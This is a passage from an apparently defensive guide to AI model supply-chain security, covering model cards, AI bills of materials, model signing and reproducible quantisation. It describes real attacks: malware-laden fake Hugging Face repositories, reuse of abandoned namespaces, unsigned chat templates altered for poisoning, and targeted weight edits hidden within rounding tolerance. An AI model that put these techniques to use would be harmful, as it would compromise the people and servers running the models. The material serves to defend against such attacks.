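Large companies don't necessarily disclose more, even though they have more staff to write documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores major developers on what they disclose about their models. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information about 10 companies, scored it against 100 indicators and let the companies contest the scores. For the second, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and some disclosed information they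 had never published. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies rather than growing secrecy. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

The 2024 experience shows that companies sometimes hold information they will release when somebody asks in a standard form, so a buyer with a contract to offer can ask too.

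All of these studies measure whether a publisher has provided information. A training data field counts as filled even if the statement in it is false, so a complete card is only a better starting point for the checks in the table.

### Copied cards and borrowed names

The fake Privacy Filter repository had a very complete card because it was copied from OpenAI's. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy even kept the link to OpenAI's genuine PDF. The only difference was that it told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

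A reader who judged the card on its quality would have trusted it, but comparing it with the original in a text-comparison program would have revealed the added instruction. This comparison takes a few minutes and works whenever a card claims to describe another publisher's model, provided that the reviewer has found the publisher's real card.

The link to the PDF doesn't show that the repository is OpenAI's, because anybody can link to OpenAI. A reviewer needs a link from a site that OpenAI controls to the exact repository. The fake could not have had one unless the attacker had also broken into that site. Likes don't help either, since most of the fake's likes came from automated accounts.

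Attackers don't need to copy a card if the name is persuasive enough. HiddenLayer traced some of the same accounts to another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malware in April. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after a real developer's models, and others combined several famous names, as hobbyists' merged models often do. OWASP describes a related trick. After WizardLM's developers withdrew the model, an attacker could attract people still looking for it by publishing malware under the same name.

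The largest recent case also involved the Qwen name. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. The attacker disguised them as small Qwen2 models for testing and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. As with other attacks of this type, the user first had to allow the repository's code to run.

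Antipov describes the names and files of these repositories but not the text of their cards, so the case shows that the attacker borrowed names but not whether the attacker also copied Qwen's documentation. The download count also doesn't show how many servers the attacker infected. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the first accounts, the attacker published 19 more repositories within days. At least one copy of the main fake was still online when Antipov's article appeared.

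Checking the publisher would have shown that the name was misleading. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face belongs to an account called `Qwen`, which links to the project's website and code repository, and a reviewer can follow the website back to the account. MENXIANGYU is a different account, though that alone doesn't make the repository malicious. Unsloth's copy of Inkling 2 Mini, for example, also comes from an account other than the original developer's. But Qwen's reputation is no reason to trust MENXIANGYU's files, so the reviewer has to assess MENXIANGYU itself.

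### Whether a self-written card is evidence

A reasonable critic could say that a model card provides no evidence when the model's publisher wrote it. A statement is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to make it when the claim is false. Suppose nine in ten uploaders whose model descends from Llama say so on the card, and nine in ten uploaders whose model does not descend from Llama falsely say that it does. Reading "based on Llama" should then leave the reader's opinion unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues accepted part of this point in the original model card paper. As Posit quotes them, a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the people who create it.

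The critic is right about the copied Privacy Filter card, whose text was equally available to OpenAI and to the attacker.

The argument is weaker when a false statement could get the publisher into trouble. Suppose a supplier under contract, knowing that the buyer could find out and sue, would name Llama as the base model nine times in ten if that were true and one time in twenty if it were false. The statement is then 18 times as likely to appear when it is true, so a buyer who started at 50% should end up about 95% confident. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but they illustrate that a card's value depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered and what happens to the liar afterwards. A company that sells models could lose customers, while somebody known only by a username can open another account the same day.

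Even an anonymous card can be useful, because it gives a reviewer specific claims to test. If the uploader states a base model, a size and a score, the reviewer can compare these claims with the files and the model's answers, and one clear contradiction is a good reason to reject the whole upload. The stated dimensions of the fake Qwen2 model, which had 10 kilobytes of weights, were enough to reject it. An attacker can avoid contradictions by keeping the card vague, but a reviewer can treat vagueness as a reason to choose another model.

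The reviewer should save a dated copy of the model card. On Hugging Face, the card is a file in a repository that keeps its history, so the reviewer should also record the commit. Without a copy, the buyer will have nothing to hold the publisher to if the publisher quietly edits a claim or deletes the repository.

Suppose the publisher claims in the card for `support-8b-4bit` that the model is a 4-bit version of a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on real support conversations, and that it keeps 98% of the unquantised model's accuracy. The reviewer can split this into separate claims. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the GGUF file should show both numbers. To check the accuracy claim, the retailer can compare the two versions on the same questions if the support firm's original is still available. Checking descent from Llama requires comparing the weights. Nobody outside the support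 firm can confirm that the conversations were real, so the reviewer should record that claim as the publisher's statement, dated and marked "unconfirmed".

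## Recording models in an AI bill of materials

The retailer now has a package list, scan results and notes on two model cards in different places. An AIBOM can hold most of this in one machine-readable file that a customer, an auditor or another tool can read. A program can check that the file is well-formed but not that its contents are true, and much of the file's information about models comes from their cards.

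### What an AIBOM adds to an SBOM

An SBOM entry for a Python package needs only a name, a version, a licence and a list of dependencies. An entry for a model also has to cover the models it was derived from, its training data, its tokenizer and its chat template. Both main SBOM formats have fields for this information. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, added them in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added them in 2024.

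OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends treating a model repository as a package and listing its files as separate components. An author can give the configuration file, each Python script and each weight file its own entry, then declare the list complete. A reader can then see that the repository contains Python code without downloading the repository.

This is a short CycloneDX entry for the retailer's chat model, with the commit and the hash cut to seven characters:

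```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "support-8b-4bit.gguf",
  "version": "4e1f9c7",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-user/support-8b-4bit@4e1f9c7#support-8b-4bit.gguf",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b71d03e" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-firm/support-8b"
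    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "datasets": [{
        "type": "dataset",
        "name": "example-firm/support-conversations"
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it records | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | That the component is a model | Whoever writes the entry |
| `name`, `version` | The file and the commit | Hugging Face's record of the repository |
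| `purl` | The package URL; the part after `#` picks out one file, since a repository may hold several quantised versions | The repository's name, the commit and the file name |
| `hashes` | A fingerprint of the file | The retailer's own copy |
| `licenses` | The terms of use | The licence tag on the card |
| `pedigree` | The models it came from | The `base_model` line on the card |
| `task` | What the model does | Hugging Face's task label, which the uploader can set |
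| `datasets` | The training data | The dataset list on the card |

The last four rows depend on what the anonymous uploader wrote. If the base model is Llama 3.1, the licence in this entry is wrong, because the uploader can't replace Meta's terms. A validator would still accept it, since `Apache-2.0` is a real licence code. The ancestor has no version because the `base_model` line names a repository but not a commit, so even a truthful entry doesn't show which weights the uploader started from.

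The CycloneDX guide's sample entry for Alibaba's Qwen-7B contains a well-formed value that looks wrong. The entry lists the training approach as "supervised", which the guide defines as learning from labelled examples, but describes the model as pretrained on web texts, books and code. By the guide's definitions, "self-supervised" would fit better.

### How SPDX 3 differs

SPDX 3 divides its fields into profiles, each covering one subject, such as licensing or security. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, by Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), describes how a working group wrote the AI and Dataset profiles. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. To encourage adoption, it required only the few that real projects were most likely to have. The five required for models cover the supplier, version, release date, download location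 and purpose. None identifies a base model or a dataset, so a model's entry can include every required field without recording the model's lineage.

The main structural difference between CycloneDX and SPDX is how they link a model to information about it. CycloneDX puts the model card's information inside the model's entry, although an author can also describe a dataset separately and refer to it. SPDX treats models and datasets as separate elements and joins them with named relationships such as `trainedOn`. If somebody withdraws a dataset over a privacy complaint, an organisation with SPDX records can search for every model with a `trainedOn` link to it.

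SPDX also has fields for the application's domain, compliance with industry standards and the energy a model consumes. Rajbahadur and colleagues regard CycloneDX as a credible alternative, and note that organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. The better choice for the retailer is probably the format its existing tools can read.

Both formats are still changing. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), the first release candidate updates both profiles and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. SPDX published it for testing and warned that some features might change before the final release. The CycloneDX group says it based its model card fields largely on an early toolkit from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and plans significant improvements.

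### What a generator copies

Few people write AI bills of materials by hand. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator, also called ALOHA, that takes a Hugging Face model's name and requests the model's metadata and card. It copies each item into the matching CycloneDX field, then does the same for every dataset listed in the metadata. OWASP describes its own generator similarly, as a tool that analyses and organises the available information and scores how well the publisher has documented the model.

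D'Avino and colleagues acknowledge that any omission or inaccuracy in a card carries over into the AIBOM. A generator run on the fake Privacy Filter repository would presumably have copied much of OpenAI's documentation into the correct fields. The resulting AIBOM would have differed from the real model's mainly in the publisher's name, the commit and the links.

The copying can also make a claim look better supported than it is. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines the author of an SBOM as the organisation that operates the tool, regardless of who made the component. If the retailer generates an AIBOM for `support-8b-4bit`, the retailer is its author. A customer who receives the file will see a statement about training data under the name of a company they know, although it came from someone identified only by a username.

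Generators also miss information that is on the card. Hugging Face offers a template for cards, but few publishers follow it closely. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, D'Avino and colleagues found 699 cards with the template's heading "Uses" and 1,189 with "Usage". They programmed ALOHA to recognise common variants, but it still left 39% of the fields blank when they tested it on 312 popular models. The researchers then checked the cards for the missing items. Of these, 77.6% weren't on the cards and 21.6% were under headings the tool didn't recognise. The rest were on cards that readers could open only after accepting conditions.

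Two generators may also put the same fact in different places. The CycloneDX guide records a base model under `pedigree`, while ALOHA puts it in a general list of extra properties. A program that looks for base models only under `pedigree` would find none in ALOHA's output.

Other tools record what they find in code or model files. The developer of AIROM, the scanner that looks for model names in code, complains that most generators just "render a model card". AIROM's entries give the file and line where it found each model, the method it used and a confidence score. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom in October. Pitloom reads metadata from model files, including PyTorch and Safetensors files. These tools give better evidence of which model a program uses or what a file contains, but neither can inspect the training data.

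### How complete generated AIBOMs are

Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's generator on every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads and analysed the 97,940 AIBOMs it produced.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and purl | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
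| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics | 0% |

Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text.

The figures at the bottom of the table probably reflect how the generator works more than what the cards contain. D'Avino and colleagues found use cases on 24.7% of the cards in their sample and performance results on 13.1%, so these can't be missing from all 97,940. They drew their sample from 1,643 models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes, and found descriptions for 43% of it. At that rate, about 700 of the 1,643 models have a description, over three times the 211 that Erfan and colleagues found in a far larger set. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts data may affect which fields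 appear. Some of the empty fields, such as `autonomyType`, share names with fields in SPDX's AI profile, and Hugging Face's metadata has no equivalent for a tool to copy.

The figures for licences and datasets are more reliable, because publishers put both in the card's structured metadata, where a program can find them easily. Models with a linked paper were also better documented. Publishers named a dataset for 65% of these models, compared with 35% of the others.

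### How the completeness score works

OWASP's generator gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories with fixed weights, and calculates

```
category score = fields present / fields in the category × weight
final score    = sum of the category scores × penalty factor
```

The penalty factor is 1 if nothing important is missing. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce the score by 5%. Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce it by 10%, and four or more by 20%.

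The average AIBOM works out like this:

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

A single 5% penalty reduces the total from 57.0 to about 54.2. Erfan and colleagues report a mean of 54.31, so nearly every AIBOM must have received the penalty.

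The lowest score in the set was 46.6 out of 100. Taking the lowest value seen in each category gives 49.1 points, which the same penalty reduces to 46.6. Nearly all of those points come from items that a generator can supply for any repository, such as a serial number, the model's name and a link back to its page. A score of 54 therefore doesn't mean that the publisher has documented about half of what matters. The average model scored fewer than eight points above the lowest-scoring one, and the best scored 68.7.

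A false statement adds as many points to the score as a true one. The share of the basic component category that was filled in ranged from 71.5% to 85.5%, and the licence was the only field there that varied much between models, so a licence tag seems to add about 2.8 points before the penalty. The uploader of `support-8b-4bit` would get those points for a tag that contradicts Meta's terms.

A high score also does not show that a model came from its original developer. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were quantised copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A buyer should ignore the total score and check the few fields that matter for the decision, starting with the base model, the datasets and the licence.

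### Separating statements from findings

The retailer can make its own AIBOM more useful by recording the source of each claim. CycloneDX lets an organisation add its own properties to an entry, for instance:

```json
"properties": [
  { "name": "example-retailer:base-model:source",
    "value": "model card at commit 4e1f9c7" },
  { "name": "example-retailer:base-model:status",
    "value": "unconfirmed" }
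]
```

A reviewer who later compares the weights can change the status and add the method and date. Other organisations' tools can't interpret these properties without an explanation, but they should at least keep them.

In its guidance, CISA asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld. The retailer should write "unknown" for the uploader's calibration data. A supplier that won't name its base model should write that it is withholding the name, so that a buyer can ask why.

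The recipient of an AIBOM has more trouble than its author. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, most users cannot verify that an AIBOM matches what the developer shipped. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes producing a signed AIBOM during training, which could help with new models but not with those already on Hugging Face.

### What official texts require

In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, urges policymakers to encourage AI vendors to provide AIBOMs. Several governments have published guidance on bills of materials, and India's covers AIBOMs as well as SBOMs. The table compares two EU laws with two documents that national agencies published jointly in 2026.

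| Text | Force and dates | What it asks people to disclose | What checking it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Voluntary, May 2026 | 50 items about a system, its models and its data | None |
| CISA's general SBOM elements | Guidance, 29 July 2026 | 17 data fields | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law; in application since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | None by the buyer; the European Commission may investigate |
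| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; main duties from 11 December 2027 | An SBOM in the technical documentation | Due diligence on other people's components |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, sorts its items for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) into seven groups. For a model, the items include the producer, a hash of the weights, the licence and the predecessor model. For a dataset, they include the origin and the method of collection. A model can have several producers, so the AIBOM's author can name both the laboratory that developed it and the firm that fine-tuned it. If the author has no access to the model file, as with a hosted model, the hash should be recorded as "unknown". ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, presents the list in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as what people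 can reasonably expect from such a document. The working group says that an AIBOM is not sufficient on its own and needs to feed tools such as vulnerability scanners.

CISA's document, which agencies from more than a dozen other countries helped to write, replaces US guidance from 2021. It adds fields for a component's hash and licence, the SBOM author's signature and the tool that made the SBOM. It covers AI software but adds nothing specific to AI, and refers readers to the G7 list instead. The SBOM's author may leave out files that aren't code, so an SBOM could follow the guidance without listing a Safetensors file.

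CISA expects recipients to be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the SBOM doesn't list the affected component. That seems optimistic, given how many packages the tools missed in tests on source repositories. The document puts methods for confirming an SBOM's accuracy outside its scope, though it suggests binary analysis to look for missing components.

The AI Act goes further because the Commission can fine a provider that supplies misleading information. It can also demand documents and test the model itself. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture, size and licence, and the type and provenance of its training data. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but still need a public summary of their training content.

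These duties may not apply to the parts of the supply chain that the retailer knows least about. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantisation and fine-tuning on support conversations would both use far less. The laboratory therefore has these duties, but the support firm and the anonymous uploader almost certainly don't.

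The AI Act has separate documentation duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chat service that answers questions about orders is unlikely to count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must describe any third-party models they used and assess the system before selling it, in some cases with an outside body. Most of these duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the current text may give different dates.

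The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, when the Act's other main duties begin, they must also produce a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. CISA notes that the SBOM is part of the technical documentation. Manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but needn't publish it. The Act doesn't require entries for datasets or base models.

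Its due diligence duty comes closer than anything else in these texts to requiring a buyer to verify a component. A manufacturer must take care that components from others, including open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. The preamble suggests checking that a component receives security updates, looking it up in a vulnerability database or running further security tests. A manufacturer would learn almost nothing about a model's weights from a vulnerability database, so one that builds `support-8b-4bit` into a product would have to rely mainly on tests.

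## Tying a file to its publisher with hashes, signatures and attestations

A model card or AIBOM entry names a model, but the name doesn't show that the document describes the files on the retailer's disk. SCA has the same gap, because a tool that finds a model's name in code doesn't check which files the hub sends. The retailer can close part of the gap itself by recording a hash of the files it reviewed. It needs a signature to learn who published them, and a signed record of the training or conversion to learn how the publisher made them.

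### How a model's name can change hands

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account and a repository, as in `example-user/support-8b-4bit`. When somebody deletes an account, anyone can register its name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an attacker could register the abandoned account name, recreate the repository and upload a malicious model. Programs that still use the old name would then download the attacker's files.

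If the owner deleted the account, downloads fail until an attacker registers its name, so users have some warning. Users get no warning if the owner first moved the models to another account, for instance after a company takeover, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and users' programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes priority over the redirect.

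Saraf and Balassiano, of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a program that gave them remote control. Both platforms deployed the model, and the researchers gained access to the environment that ran it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

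They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to model names an attacker could claim, though this count doesn't show how many were attacked. A reviewer can check a name by opening the model's page. If Hugging Face redirects to a different account and the old account no longer exists, anybody could take the old name.

### Pinning a commit and a hash

By default, a loading call fetches the newest version of whatever has the requested name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means specifying an exact commit. For the retailer's chat model, the configuration file would read:

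```
model: example-user/support-8b-4bit
revision: 4e1f9c7
```

The real file should contain the full 40-character commit identifier. Git computes this identifier from the files and their history, so somebody who takes over the account can't feasibly attach it to different files. A request for the pinned commit will either return the original files or fail. The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag name, but whoever controls the repository can move either one to new files, as the attacker did with trivy-action's tags.

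The retailer should also keep its own copy of the reviewed files, with a SHA-256 hash of each. It can then keep running the model if the uploader deletes the repository, and can check later copies from any source against the hashes. A pin shows only that the files are the ones somebody reviewed, so they may still contain something malicious that the reviewer missed.

The server also has to be set up to check the hash. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes can refuse to start a container whose image lacks a valid signature, but the container often downloads its model after that check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes checking the model in the component that downloads it. The proposal is for KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, but KServe's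 developers had not yet accepted it.

Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. For a ten-minute download, that is less than a second compared with up to about five minutes. Either way, the check happens only once, so another container that shares the storage could alter the files afterwards, and a server that restarts may reuse them without a second check.

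### Signing a model step by step

A pin ties the files to the retailer's own review, but tying them to their publisher requires the publisher's signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS, a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Suppose the support firm uses OMS to sign its original, unquantised model.

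1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. It can divide very large files into portions and hash several at once.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. OMS writes the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, a system for signed supply-chain records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) breaks such a statement into one or more subjects (here, the files), a predicate (what the signer claims about them) and the predicate's type.
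3. It signs the manifest. The firm can use a secret key of its own or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, an employee or an automated build logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The certificate expires soon afterwards, so the firm has no permanent key for a thief to steal.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete old ones.
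5. The program saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

CoSAI prefers one signed manifest to a separate signature for each file, because users then verify only one signature. They can still check only the files they need, which helps when a repository holds the same weights in several formats.

To verify the model, the retailer runs a command like this:

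```
model_signing verify support-8b/ \
  --signature support-8b.sig \
  --identity "releases@example-firm" \
  --identity_provider "PROVIDER"
```

The provider is the service where the signer logged in. The program checks that the signature matches the manifest, that the certificate belongs to the expected identity, and that the log contains the signature. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and verification fails if there is any mismatch.

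The signer's expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the repository, such as the publisher's own website. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files under their own account, and verification would still have succeeded for a user who copied the expected identity from their model card.

The user should also check which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, so an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. This can happen in a Safetensors repository, which stores the template separately from the weights. A GGUF file contains the template, so signing the file covers it. Signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack in that study.

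### What the public log adds

A publisher can search the log for signatures made in its name. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to do this regularly, because an unexpected entry may mean someone else is using their account.

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore partly because its log prevents an attacker from secretly giving different users different models. A publisher could presumably still sign two versions, but anyone could find both signatures in the log. The account Mir2k replaced its clean templates with malicious ones in November. If it had signed both versions, the log would have held a dated record of the change.

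The log doesn't stop a bad release. If the attacker who hijacked LiteLLM had also controlled an account that could sign its releases, the malicious versions would have had valid signatures. LiteLLM's maintainers might have noticed the log entries, but users could have installed the malicious versions before then.

The log also doesn't record where a user got a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher signs one file and uploads it to two sites, the signatures are identical. This is convenient for a user who downloads from a mirror, but a company that allows downloads only from approved sites needs another way to enforce that rule.

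### How many models carry a signature

Few models had signatures in 2023, apparently the last year with a published count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face from that year and found signatures on about 1,240, or 0.1%. Hugging Face labelled only 296 of these as valid. The researchers couldn't determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. These were signatures on Git commits, and OMS didn't exist yet, so the count is a poor guide to how many publishers use OMS today.

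On Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, 97.1% of files had signatures that year because the site requires them. On Docker Hub, where signing is optional, 1.0% did. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid, and more than 99% of the failures came from problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or could not be found. Sigstore's temporary keys should avoid many of these problems.

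NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the catalogue's page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but the user relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta.

Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, has tried signing models automatically. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's account, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. OpenSSF calls the work both an integration and an experiment, so it isn't clear whether ordinary uploads are now signed.

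OpenSSF also claims that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a fake account. That seems too strong, because a fake account with a name like `meta-llama-official` would get a valid signature too. Anyone who broke into Meta's real account could also upload a malicious model, and the site would sign it automatically.

Hugging Face shows whether a commit has a valid Git signature, but it doesn't appear to verify OMS signatures. A publisher can still put an OMS signature file in a Hugging Face repository for users to verify themselves. CoSAI wants hubs to verify signatures and reject any model that has an invalid signature or contains files not listed in the manifest. It also advises users to verify the model again before loading it.

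### Attesting how a model was trained

A signed manifest covers only the finished files. To document how it made them, the publisher needs an attestation, a signed statement about the process that is bound to the files' hashes. If the publisher alone writes the attestation, it is only as reliable as a signed model card. A training attestation is more useful when an independent system observes the training and signs the record.

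*AIBoMGen* describes a training platform to which an engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes into an in-toto record, generates a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to that record, and signs both. Anyone with the platform's public key can check a dataset or model against the recorded hashes.

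Generating the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job, which was about 3% of the shortest training run (13 seconds for five passes) and 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds for a hundred). The researchers used small models on a single machine. Hashing terabytes of training text would take far longer, though so would the training.

The larger drawback is that the platform restricts engineers. They can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype also supports only TensorFlow, and only models that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images, so the support firm couldn't have used it to fine-tune a language model.

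Users also have to trust the platform. It signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole that key could sign false records, as could an attacker who escaped from a training container. The platform relies partly on Keras's safe loading mode to block malicious code in models engineers submit, but Digregorio and colleagues showed that Keras versions before 3.11.3 had flaws in such protections. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back a production version, which would at least separate the observer from the company selling the model.

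A platform like this can establish which dataset went into a training job, but not whether the dataset was clean. It checks the data's format and structure, so poisoned data in a valid format would pass. If somebody later discovered the poisoning, the hash in the attestation would identify the models trained on that exact dataset.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate, linked and signed records for the training data, code, configuration and weights. A user could follow the links from a running service back to its datasets or, if a library used in training turned out to have a vulnerability, find which models it had helped to produce. The paper somewhat overstates the contrast with SPDX and CycloneDX, since SPDX 3 can already link a model to its data through `trainedOn`. TAIBOM's main addition is the signature on each record.

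TAIBOM's hashes can reveal that somebody altered a dataset after its owner signed it, but not that the data was already poisoned when it was signed. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their framework doesn't mean "secure".

Other designs rely on hardware instead of a platform's operator. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment and sign a statement of which program ran there. *AIBoMGen* describes two systems that use this feature. Atlas uses Intel processors to keep a public ledger of the steps in a model's training and use. Laminator produces cards with signed claims about a model's training, behavior and statistical properties. These records would be much harder for an operator to falsify, and engineers might be able to run their own code.

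*AIBoMGen* criticises both for depending on particular hardware and for not using standard AIBOM formats. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such protected areas. The paper presents a competing system, but it is right that both depend on particular hardware. Like a platform's record, a hardware attestation can't show that the data was clean.

### Why quantisation breaks the chain

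Because quantisation changes the hash, no signature by the laboratory or the support firm would cover `support-8b-4bit`. The anonymous uploader could sign the file, but the signature would show only who uploaded it, and a dishonest uploader could also sign a file with a backdoor.

The retailer could in principle repeat the quantisation and compare the hash of the result with that of the uploader's file. If they matched, the file would be a faithful conversion no matter who made it. Software developers already do this with ordinary programs, and independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether it works for models. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no GGUF weights, and looked for the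 information an exact rebuild needs.

| Information | Repositories, of 198 |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration data obtainable | 148 |
| Release of the quantisation program stated on the card | 19 |
| Build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings) | 0 |

None of the 198 had everything, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. A determined reviewer might still be able to reproduce the files by trying several likely environments.

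The environment matters because it can affect rounding. Quantisation programs divide the weights into blocks and search for a scale for each block that keeps the error small. They store each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. When two scales are almost equally good, this tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

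Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. They reproduced one exactly using only the information on the model cards. The cards didn't say whether the compiler had combined operations or which parts of the model the publisher had stored at higher precision. With both details, they reproduced seven files on an Intel-type processor and five on an Arm processor. They never reproduced the eighth, which came from an older release of the program.

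They also tried to recreate one repository's calibration file from the text its publisher had used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore needs to release the calibration file itself, not just the text.

If reviewers accept a rebuild that is only nearly identical, an attacker could hide changes within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with about 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, roughly two million small random changes could pass as ordinary rounding differences. A few well-chosen changes can have a larger effect. In one test, a targeted edit made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of three statistical checks detected it.

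Rebuilding a random sample of blocks doesn't solve the problem either. The chance of catching a change is approximately

```
1 − (1 − share of blocks checked) ^ (number of blocks altered)
```

If an attacker altered ten blocks, checking 1% of the model would catch the change about 10% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would require checking about 26% of the model, and changes to fewer blocks would be harder to catch.

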